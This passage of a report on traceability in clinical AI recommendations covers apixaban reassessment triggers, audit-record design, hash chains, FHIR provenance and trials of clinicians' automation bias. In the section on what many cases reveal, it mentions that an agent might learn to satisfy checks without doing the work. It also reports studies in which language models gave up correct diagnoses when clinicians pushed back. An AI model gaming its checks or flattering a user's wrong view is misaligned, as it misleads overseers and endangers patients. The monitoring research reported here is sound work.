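The long list contains 96 more important alerts than the short one, but the doctor deals with 96 fewer important alerts when using it. At two minutes each, 25 alerts would also take 50 minutes a day. The result depends on how much attention is assumed to fall. The long list would be better if the doctor still considered more than 71% of its alerts properly (324 ÷ 456), so a hospital should measure that share before adding triggers.

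Some triggers need no separate alert. The apixaban patient's 80th birthday is known in advance, so the clinic can book a weight check and a blood test for that week. A nurse or pharmacist can work through a weekly list of overdue tests. The clinic can then reserve interruptive alerts for changes that cannot wait, such as a new prescription for ketoconazole.

### Which steps have evidence

Evidence about AI-written triggers is strongest for the writing step. Physicians write fuller conditional plans with a program's help, although the gain for reassessment was small and the measure was insensitive. Ordinary code can reliably compare a new laboratory value with a threshold, but language models have a mixed record of recognizing that a patient's condition has changed and revising their output.

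The evidence on whether warnings are delivered and acted on comes from ordinary test results, drug alerts and antibiotic reviews. It suggests that many failures happen after the warning has arrived, when better text from a model would make little difference. The antibiotic trial is the best sign that hospitals can get better at acting on warnings, and it required training and feedback as well as a review date.

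None of these studies followed a trigger from an AI recommendation to a change in a patient's treatment. A trial could do so by giving some clinics recommendations with triggers and others the same recommendations without them. The researchers would measure how often a premise failed, how soon someone reconsidered the treatment, and how many patients came to harm in the meantime. They would have to look for failed premises in both groups, because counting completed alerts would miss every failure that no trigger covered.

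## What an audit record must hold, and how a case is reconstructed from it

When nobody acts on a trigger, the failure may go unnoticed until the patient is harmed. A reviewer then has to establish what information the system had months earlier. The patient's current chart is a poor guide, because staff have since added results, corrected entries and changed prescriptions. The audit record therefore has to preserve the information the system had when it made the recommendation, the recommendation itself, and what people did in response.

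| What to store | In the apixaban case | What a reviewer could not settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data as the system received them | 79 years 8 months; 58 kg; creatinine 1.4 mg/dL, five months old; the drug list | Whether the system had a wrong value or misused a right one |
| Versions of the model, prompt and medical evidence | Model and prompt versions; US label of April 2025 | Which other patients the same fault could affect |
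| Evidence links | Each patient value; section 2.1 of the label | Which rule the dose was meant to follow |
| Options considered | 5 mg and 2.5 mg, with the reason for rejecting 2.5 mg | Whether the system compared the two doses |
| Stated uncertainty | About a 1 in 10 chance that her usual creatinine was already at the cut-off | Whether the doctor had a reason to repeat the test |
| Reassessment triggers | Her 80th birthday, with the action due and the person responsible | Whether anyone planned for the change |
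| What the clinician saw | The dose and the birthday trigger; the creatinine's date only after a click | Whether the doctor could have noticed the old result |
| What the clinician did | Accepted 5 mg; ordered no blood test | Whether the prescription followed the advice |

Designers can easily overlook the need to record what the clinician saw. Alu and Oluwadare propose displaying a short recommendation with a few main citations and letting the clinician open further layers of detail. This saves time, but a clinician who never opened the layer with the creatinine's date did not see the warning that the system had produced. The record needs to include which layers the clinician opened.

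Alu and Oluwadare describe a log entry with fields for the time, user, session, question, patient data, retrieved documents, chain of inference and output. It has no fields for the model version, the stated uncertainty or the clinician's decision. Their design covers medical evidence better, because the system also logs every update to its library, so an auditor could determine which guidelines the library contained on a given day.

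### ClinGuard's decision record

*ClinGuard* has a more detailed schema. The framework supervises software agents that coordinate care, for example by sending referrals, and does not give clinical advice. Its developers tried it on stored and synthetic records, not in live care, and three of them have applied for a patent on the underlying methods. In their worked example, an agent proposes to send a referral for a patient who needs a place in a nursing facility.

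| Part of the record | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Patient data | A time, a digest (a short code computed from the data) and four pointers into the health record |
| Evidence | A hospital procedure that requires a screening form; an outside source on what nursing facilities can handle |
| Rules applied | Referral rule, version 2.1: failed, form missing. Medication rule, version 1.9: passed |
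| Options considered | Facility X: close to family, but nobody has verified that it can treat the patient. Facility Y: can give intravenous antibiotics, but is outside the insurer's network |
| Verdict | Revise: attach the form, then try again |
| Sign-off | Case manager, pending |
| Action | A draft task to obtain the form |

A reviewer can see from this why the referral stopped and what was wrong with each facility. The patient data are harder to recover, because one of the four pointers is a search for the patient's latest creatinine, which will return a different value after the next blood test. The digest would show that the data had changed, but a reviewer could not recover the old result from it. To reconstruct the case, the hospital must also keep a copy of the values or point to a fixed version of each one.

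The published fields identify the exact build of the checking software, but they do not include the version or prompt of the language model that drafted the proposal, or what the clinician saw. ClinGuard uses "trigger event" to mean whatever opened the case, such as a discharge order. Its closest equivalent to a reassessment trigger is a timeout: if a facility does not acknowledge the referral within four hours, the software alerts a case manager.

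Keeping such a record took little time in the developers' tests. ClinGuard's own steps took about a tenth of a second in a transaction of about 25 seconds, nearly all of which was spent waiting for the language model. But none of the 674 transactions reached approval, partly because the stored data lacked required forms, so the tests produced no record of an approved action. The developers also planted outdated patient data in 300 proposals, and ClinGuard caught every case. They had chosen the planted faults to match its checks, so errors that arise in practice may be harder to catch.

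If ClinGuard cannot write to its log, it does not authorize any action. This rules out unrecorded actions, but a log failure could delay care, so a hospital needs a manual procedure for that case.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Reviewers also need to know whether anyone has altered the record since the patient came to harm. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safer way to run clinical agents and lists changing the log to justify an earlier decision as one of the main threats. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any text into a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a different one.

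In this invented example, the digests have only four characters, whereas real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Digest of the previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March: system recommends 5 mg | 0000 | 8c1e |
| 2 | 2 March: Dr Adams accepts and takes responsibility for the birthday trigger | 8c1e | 41b7 |
| 3 | 2 July: system sends the birthday trigger to Dr Adams | 41b7 | f09a |

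1. The software computes the digest of entry 1, which is 8c1e.
2. It copies 8c1e into entry 2, then computes the digest of the whole of entry 2, including that code. The result is 41b7.
3. It copies 41b7 into entry 3 and repeats the calculation, which gives f09a.

Suppose someone later replaces "Dr Adams" with "Dr Brown" in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the entry's digest gets 95d3, but entry 3 still contains 41b7, so the chain is broken. To hide the edit, the person would have to rewrite entry 3 and every entry after it. *ClinGuard* makes this harder by signing each entry with a secret key. Its software checked a chain of 100,000 entries in about two thirds of a second.

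An insider who controls both the log and the key can still rebuild the whole chain. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still match without entry 3. ClinGuard therefore requires the hospital to send the latest digest regularly to an outside witness, use storage that prevents overwriting, and give its oversight staff a read-only copy. If the witness has f09a, a chain that ends in 41b7 is incomplete. Entries written since the last digest was sent can still be changed or deleted undetected, so a hospital that sends one each night could lose up to a day of entries.

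A hash chain also does not show whether an entry was true. If a nurse types 68 kg instead of 58 kg, the chain will securely preserve the wrong weight. An event that the software never logged leaves no gap in the chain.

Alu and Oluwadare would store the digests on a distributed ledger, a log that several approved institutions keep jointly. ClinGuard's developers argue that this adds overhead within a single hospital without strengthening the guarantee, if the hospital uses their other safeguards. A shared ledger makes more sense between parties with no common authority, such as a hospital and an insurer, because neither can then rewrite the log alone.

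### Standard formats for the record

Auditors who work with several hospitals need a common format. W3C PROV, the standard vocabulary for provenance, divides the record into entities, activities and agents. In the apixaban case, the creatinine result, the label and the recommendation are entities. The system's run on 2 March is an activity. The system and the doctor are agents.

Health software commonly exchanges data in FHIR, a standard from HL7 that divides a patient's record into units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a prescription. FHIR's Provenance resource, which HL7 modelled on W3C PROV, records how a piece of data came to be. A separate resource, AuditEvent, records who did what and when, including cases where software only reads data.

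An audit needs both the audit trail and Provenance. In an example from HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, the audit trail shows that an AI system searched a patient's full history, while Provenance lists only the information the system used. In the apixaban case, Provenance might list the woman's age, weight and creatinine but no interacting drugs. Only the audit trail could show whether the system had opened her drug list.

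HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, part of the draft of the next FHIR version, has a field for tracking whether anyone acted on a recommendation. It also advises pointing to a specific version of each resource, which would solve the problem of the changing creatinine search. HL7 expects several systems to log the same event. The duplicates are useful because if the sending system logged a message but the receiving system did not, the message probably got lost between them.

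*AI Transparency on FHIR* is HL7's guide to marking AI output. HL7 put it to a ballot in January 2026 and was still resolving comments in August, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026). The current text requires the label AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", on every resource that AI has influenced. The label does not identify the model or show whether a person reviewed its output. An optional Provenance resource can hold those details, along with the prompt and the patient data supplied. HL7 has also added a way to record how certain an AI inference is. The guide relies on the software that produces the data to declare that it used AI, and does not cover how to detect undeclared use.

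In one of the guide's examples, an AI system analyses a patient's new laboratory results, and the doctor discusses the analysis with the patient. The patient's record keeps the final report and a list of what went into it, but not the analysis. Leaving it out keeps the chart tidy, but a reviewer auditing the case could not tell whether the doctor had followed the AI or corrected it. The hospital could avoid this by keeping the analysis in the audit record.

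Health Samurai reports that the developer Malte Sussdorff has put the guide into live use in two German practices with about ten doctors. The software turns dictation into text and proposes entries for the doctor to approve. The guide does not cover chains of AI models, so Sussdorff's team saves the speech-to-text output separately, with its own Provenance record. An auditor can then tell whether an error arose in the transcription or in the step after it. The software handles documentation, so its use provides no evidence about auditing treatment recommendations.

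### Why a replay may fail

An auditor can reconstruct a case by reading what the system stored. Replaying the case also requires the same system version, which the hospital may no longer have. Many hospitals use language models that run on a supplier's computers, and the supplier can change or withdraw those models. *ClinGuard*'s tests used gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17. The date in the name identifies the version, but a hospital cannot keep that version running. It can negotiate a period of continued access or choose a model whose files it can store. Running the supplier's newer model on the old inputs would only show what the newer model does.

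Replays also vary from run to run, because most language models choose each word partly at random. Turning off this randomness may not remove all variation, since small rounding differences can depend on what else the supplier's computers are processing. One replay is therefore weak evidence. If a model outputs the wrong dose in 5% of runs, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 replays will all give the right dose. An auditor needs 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

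Later corrections can mislead an auditor too. Suppose the laboratory finds a fault in its equipment and corrects the woman's creatinine from 1.4 to 1.6. A replay on the corrected chart would give 2.5 mg, so the original advice of 5 mg would look like a dosing error. A replay on the data as they stood on 2 March would give 5 mg, and the auditor could trace the problem to the laboratory.

ClinGuard avoids some of these difficulties by storing the language model's proposal and rerunning only its own rule-based checks. The rules give the same result each time, but rerunning them doesn't show why the model made the proposal. For apixaban, an auditor can apply the label's dosing rule to the stored values by hand. The auditor needs a replay only if the dose was wrong and they want to know which input led the model to it.

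### Storage, privacy and retention

The log itself takes little storage. ClinGuard's 100,000 test entries took up 48 megabytes. Its main tests used about 16,000 tokens per transaction, so at roughly four characters per token, keeping the full text of 100,000 transactions would take about 6.5 gigabytes, which is still little for a hospital. The effort of recording everything may be a bigger obstacle than storage. An earlier draft of HL7's guide warned that a full account of the process is very verbose and may not be justified after a model's initial use, but a hospital cannot create that account after a patient has been harmed.

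Privacy is harder, because the record is a second copy of sensitive data and the prompts may also contain patient data. HL7 expects hospitals to tightly restrict access to audit logs. Alu and Oluwadare propose putting only digests of the patient data in the log and keeping the data itself in the hospital's secure storage. The hospital can then delete a patient's data without breaking the chain, but nobody can reconstruct the case afterwards.

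A digest does not always conceal the data. Creatinine values from 0.3 to 15.0 mg/dL, in steps of 0.1, give only 148 possibilities. Anyone who knows the format can compute all 148 digests and see which one matches. Appending a long random number to the value before computing the digest prevents this, as long as the hospital keeps the number secret.

How long to keep the record, and access to the model, depends on how slowly harm can appear. A bleed may follow a wrong dose within months, but a missed cancer may take years to come to light. If a hospital keeps its records for ten years but has access to the model for only one, most late audits cannot include a replay.

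### Auditing the apixaban case

The woman received her prescription on 2 March, turned 80 on 2 July, and was in hospital with a serious bleed on 2 October, still taking 5 mg twice daily. The auditor first verifies the hash chain against the outside witness's latest digest. The auditor then compares the stored values with the original laboratory report and weight entry, and applies the April 2025 label, which gives 5 mg for those values. The log must also show that the system checked the woman's drug list for interacting drugs.

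The auditor then follows the birthday trigger from its creation to the doctor's response. Different entries would lead to different conclusions.

| What the auditor finds | What went wrong | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The stored values met two criteria, but the output was 5 mg | The recommendation was wrong | The dosing logic |
| The stored weight was 68 kg, but the scales had shown 58 kg | The input was wrong | The data entry or transfer |
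| The record contains no birthday trigger | Nobody wrote the trigger | The procedure for deriving triggers |
| The trigger was in the record, but the system sent nothing on 2 July | The trigger never fired | The scheduling software |
| The system sent it to a doctor who had left in May | The trigger reached nobody | The rule for reassigning patients |
| Dr Adams opened it and did nothing | The doctor ignored the trigger | Workload, and follow-up of open tasks |
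| Dr Adams opened it and recorded a reason for keeping 5 mg | Perhaps nothing | Nothing, if the reason was sound |

A wrong weight of 68 kg would not have changed the dose in March, because 5 mg was right at either weight. In July it could have caused harm, because a system using it would have counted only her age and left the dose at 5 mg.

An ignored trigger and a deliberate decision can look the same if the log records only "opened". Zheng and colleagues would require a reason and a responsible signer for every override, so that nobody can later pass off a failure as clinical judgement. If Dr Adams had weighed the woman at 62 kg in July and found her creatinine unchanged, keeping her on 5 mg would have been correct under the label.

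A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the log contains nothing for 2 July, the trigger may not have fired, or the software may have failed to record it. The scheduling software can prevent this ambiguity by logging daily totals, such as "1,000 patients checked, 3 triggers due, 3 sent". A day without totals then suggests that the software failed.

Finally, the auditor has to ask whether acting on the trigger would have changed the dose. If the patient still weighed 58 kg in July, the dose would have fallen to 2.5 mg. Her creatinine on admission is poor evidence of her kidney function in July, because heavy bleeding can impair the kidneys. Even a clear dosing failure does not prove that the higher dose caused the bleed, since some patients bleed on the correct dose.

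### What many cases reveal

One case can show how a failure happened, but not how often it happens. In an invented example, 400 patients with a birthday trigger turn 80 in one year.

| | Patients | Serious bleeds | Share who bled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff acted on the trigger | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Nobody acted | 100 | 4 | 4% |

A committee that reviewed only the ten bleeds would find a missed trigger in four of them and could not tell whether that was unusual. In the full set, staff missed 25% of the triggers, and patients whose trigger was missed bled twice as often as the others. With only ten bleeds, chance alone would put at least four in the missed-trigger group about one time in five. The groups may also differ in other ways, for example if frailer patients change doctors more often. Even without settling the cause, the audit is useful because it identifies 96 patients with a missed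 trigger who have not bled and whose dose someone can still check.

Comparing many records can also show where failures cluster. If 70 of the 100 missed triggers went to doctors who had left, one change to the reassignment rule would prevent most of them. If doctors keep overriding the same trigger for the same sound reason, the trigger needs changing. *ClinGuard* plans to compare results by language, insurance and site, since a system can work well on average and still fail one group of patients.

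When a supplier reports a fault, the hospital has to find everyone it may have affected. With the Provenance records that HL7 describes, one search can return every output from a particular model, prompt or source document. If one version misread weights recorded in pounds, the hospital could find the patients whose recommendations came from that version. HL7 stresses that the search only identifies outputs to review, which may not be wrong. The search fails if the hospital stored only the AIAST label.

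Changes in the pattern of decisions can be a warning even when each decision looks reasonable. ClinGuard measures how varied its own verdicts are with

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of verdicts of each kind: approve, revise, veto or escalate. If 70% are approvals, 20% revisions, 5% vetoes and 5% escalations, *H* is 0.87. If 98% are approvals and 2% revisions, it is 0.10. A fall from one to the other could mean that the agent has improved, or that it has learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly. ClinGuard compares *H* with each unit's usual level and calls for a review when it shifts, because the number alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

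Stored cases also let a hospital test a new rule before adopting it. ClinGuard requires staff to run each rule change on past transactions and review both those it newly blocks and those it newly allows. A hospital could test the European rule on creatinine clearance this way and count how many apixaban patients would need a different dose. The Cockcroft-Gault formula includes the patient's sex, which the US dosing rule does not use. A record that kept only the values behind the original recommendation would lack it, which is a reason to store everything the system received.

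## Whether clinicians check the evidence and catch errors

An audit may find a wrong dose only after it has harmed the patient. Evidence links could prevent the harm, but only if a clinician uses them in time. Take the 81-year-old woman weighing 58 kg for whom a system recommends 5 mg of apixaban and links to the US label, which requires 2.5 mg. To catch the mistake, her doctor has to:

1. open the link;
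2. read the dosing rule;
3. compare it with her age and weight;
4. conclude that the system is wrong;
5. change the prescription.

If doctors completed each of the five steps 80% of the time after completing the one before, they would catch 0.8⁵, or about a third, of such errors. The 80% is invented to show how quickly small lapses compound. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion or to miss what it omits, can cause a lapse at any step.

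### How often clinicians open the sources

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions with citations. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* relays an NBC report that about 65% of US doctors used it in one month, across almost 27 million clinical encounters. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they clicked on the sources only when they got an unexpected result. Usage logs would be better evidence than interviews, because people often misjudge their own habits.

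Checking only the surprising answers saves time, but it misses errors that look normal. The wrong recommendation for the 81-year-old would surprise few doctors, because 5 mg is the usual dose of apixaban. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, found that the chatbot often reinforced clinical decisions instead of changing them. If that is typical, doctors who open citations only when an answer surprises them leave most citations unopened.

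Checking every citation would be impractical. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, asked OpenEvidence 150 questions and received 4,979 citations, about 33 per question. At a minute per citation, one answer would take about half an hour to check. The team found no confirmed fabrications but did not test whether the references supported the answers. The review of early studies found errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate.

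Making the evidence quicker to reach might help clinicians check it. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman designed an interface for medical record summaries that lets a clinician click on a sentence to see its source. They argue that citing a whole document forces the clinician to search through long notes by hand. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for verbatim quotes, which clinicians can read without clicking.

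However, Zhang and colleagues tested models, not readers, so their results do not show that clinicians check a quote more often than a link. A quote can also mislead by being too short. For the 81-year-old, a quote stating that most patients take 5 mg twice daily would be accurate but leave out the rule that halves her dose.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The best-known trial of AI explanations predates the spread of language models in medicine. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An AI model gave estimates for six cases, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for three of them. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations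 of what the model had relied on.

| AI advice | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

With explanations, clinicians regained about two of the eleven points they lost to the biased model, and the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes no benefit. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations exposed the model's fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had this evidence on the screen, so the failure must have come after it was displayed. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation communicates. A highlighted area on an X-ray is harder to interpret than a sentence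 from a drug label, so the trial does not rule out that written evidence would work better.

Written advice from a language model can also mislead physicians, even those trained to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

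Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, it was about 28 points in each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it did not measure how flawed advice compares with no advice.

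*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of an explanation affects how accurately radiologists diagnose. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. The table gives ranges because they reported results separately for cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

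| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis, since radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with and without the reasoning. The reasoning seems to have done better than the bare diagnosis because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and because radiologists accepted its right answers more readily. An analysis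 that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning. But when the team kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, so all these comparisons are rough.

The list's poor result is awkward for designers because most prescribers in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues wanted to see competing options when a case was ambiguous. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers take five named diagnoses to be a complete set and stop thinking of others. The prescribers' preferred display also included confidence scores, which might reduce the problem.

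A doctor who agrees with wrong software advice may not be showing automation bias, because a difficult case can mislead both in the same way. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this overlap in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant produced diagnoses during every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctors could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 55.8%, and that difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09).

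Overall, the doctors in that study included the right diagnosis in their lists of up to three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. The comparison favours the assistant because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. The research team also includes staff of Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Because the experiment included so many wrong suggestions, these figures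 do not predict error rates in a clinic.

Clinicians also fail to use good advice. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues. Evidence links could therefore do harm if they only made doctors more suspicious. They need to help doctors accept correct advice as well as reject wrong advice.

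Nearly all this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. One randomized trial in live care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot or if it had written what they were already thinking. The analysis did not test whether physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes.

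### Who examines the evidence

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) studied AICare, a program that charts a patient's risk over time, lists the findings behind it and adds a summary from a language model. The researchers recorded sixteen clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics as they each assessed ten stored cases, five with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the record. The clinicians estimated either dialysis patients' risk of death within a year or the risk of premature birth.

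Screen recordings from 12 of them showed that senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior ones, and moved between the patient's history and current values about four times as often. Checking seems to have slowed the senior clinicians down. They averaged 132 seconds per case with AICare and 114 without it, while the juniors took 75 seconds with it and 111 without it. This comparison included only three juniors, and neither difference in time was statistically significant.

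Some of the senior clinicians found real faults. One chief physician noticed that the summary flagged a digestive disease although the recorded value was zero. Another distrusted the program because it weighted cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a way that contradicted conventional knowledge. Both could object because the program displayed the inputs it had used.

The effect on decisions is much less certain. At the one hospital where the team could compare accuracy, eight clinicians were right in 72.5% of assessments with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference of four assessments out of 40. The five seniors did better with AICare and the three juniors did worse, but either result could easily be chance. Confidence rose more clearly, from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. Zhu and colleagues see this as a benefit of being able to verify the program's evidence. The added confidence could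 also be a hazard, because a clinician who feels sure after looking at a chart has less reason to look at anything else.

### When the clinician's opinion shapes the model's

Clinicians often tell a language model what they suspect before asking for its answer, which can make that answer less useful as a second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this changes the answer, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model answered once from the case alone and again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

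When the list came from an expert and contained the right diagnosis, models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain came from models repeating the list. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

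The misleading lists also contained next steps that could harm the patient, which clinicians had graded by severity. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps, the most severe category, in at least one of 20 runs. A doctor who suggests a dangerous test and then finds it in the model's plan may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis every time the clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up right diagnoses 6 to 7% of the time, but they accepted valid corrections only about 27% of the time. Newer models may behave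 differently, so a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

If the audit record includes the model's answer but not what the doctor typed beforehand, a reviewer could mistake the model's repetition of the doctor's opinion for an independent second opinion.

### Why visible evidence often fails

Lack of time cannot be the only reason clinicians miss errors. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues had no time limit, and the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, yet wrong advice still misled both groups. Lack of time probably matters more in a clinic than it did in these studies.

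Readers may also treat a citation as proof. Gizmodo's writer, who is not a doctor, wrote that OpenEvidence's extensive citations made its answers look credible. Doctors may react the same way, but none of these trials compared the same wrong answer with and without citations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The strongest explanation is that the system that made the error usually also selects the evidence. In the test of Cedar, specialists who read only the program's rationale mostly reached the same wrong answers. None of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format came with a correct explanation, so readers had no mismatch to notice. The radiologists also had the scans, which may be why they rejected about 70% of those diagnoses.

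Jabbour's trial is the exception, because its explanations revealed the model's fault but still did not help much. Showing evidence is therefore not enough if readers cannot tell what it implies, and this is usually harder to tell for a diagnosis than for a dose.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

One remedy is to show clinicians what does not fit. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians training in intensive care to think aloud while planning treatment from the stored records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their software compared each patient with similar past patients and displayed "cues", such as unusual features, predicted risks or what other clinicians had done.

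The software flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease as unusual. That history was a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for further signs of heart trouble, decided that the problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who worked on this case without AI gave more than a litre. The flag prompted these four to compare conflicting evidence and reach the opposite conclusion from the one the software would have recommended. A list of features that the patient shared with similar patients had no visible influence on anyone.

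Mentioning a treatment also made physicians much more likely to consider it. For another patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, considered giving them, compared with one of the six without AI. This could help when a doctor has overlooked a good option, but a bad option would probably get more attention too. The numbers are small and the study did not measure whether the decisions were right, but it suggests that a recommendation should display the strongest finding against it, such as "age 81: meets a second criterion for the lower dose", next to the evidence in its favour.

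Another option is to change when the advice appears. Some physicians in the sepsis study wanted to see unusual features only after forming their own impression. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis and hardly helped afterwards. These findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, which raises accuracy when the advice is usually right but makes doctors more likely to be misled when it is wrong.

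Lopez and colleagues tried to protect models from clinicians' mistakes by adding a statement that the clinician was unsure of their reasoning. In the three models tested, this recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. The models also repeated harmful steps much less consistently, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous ones in at least some runs.

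They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. But the filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had suggested, and 20 runs cost more than one.

For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before entering the clinician's opinion. A hospital could also have the doctor enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing the model's answer. The software would store this diagnosis without passing it to the model, which would answer from the patient's record alone. The screen would then show both answers with the evidence on which they differ. This would take the doctor some time on every case, so it makes most sense for decisions where a mistake is dangerous and hard to reverse.

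## Should traceability be required? Current rules and the arguments

A hospital can choose to show clinicians the strongest finding against a recommendation, or to store the data behind the recommendation. Governments could also require suppliers and hospitals to do so. Rules in the United States and the European Union already cover some of this, but none of the rules described here requires a reassessment trigger.

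### US device rules: an exemption for software that clinicians can check

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

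1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

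The fourth criterion comes closest to traceability. The FDA advises developers who want to meet it to describe the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted data. Guidelines should carry a date or version, and clinicians should be able to see how the software applied the logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria.

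For the woman on apixaban, this would mean displaying her age, weight and creatinine, the April 2025 label, and the fact that she meets one of the three criteria. The age of her creatinine result is the same kind of information as the FDA's examples of an unknown, though it is not one of them.

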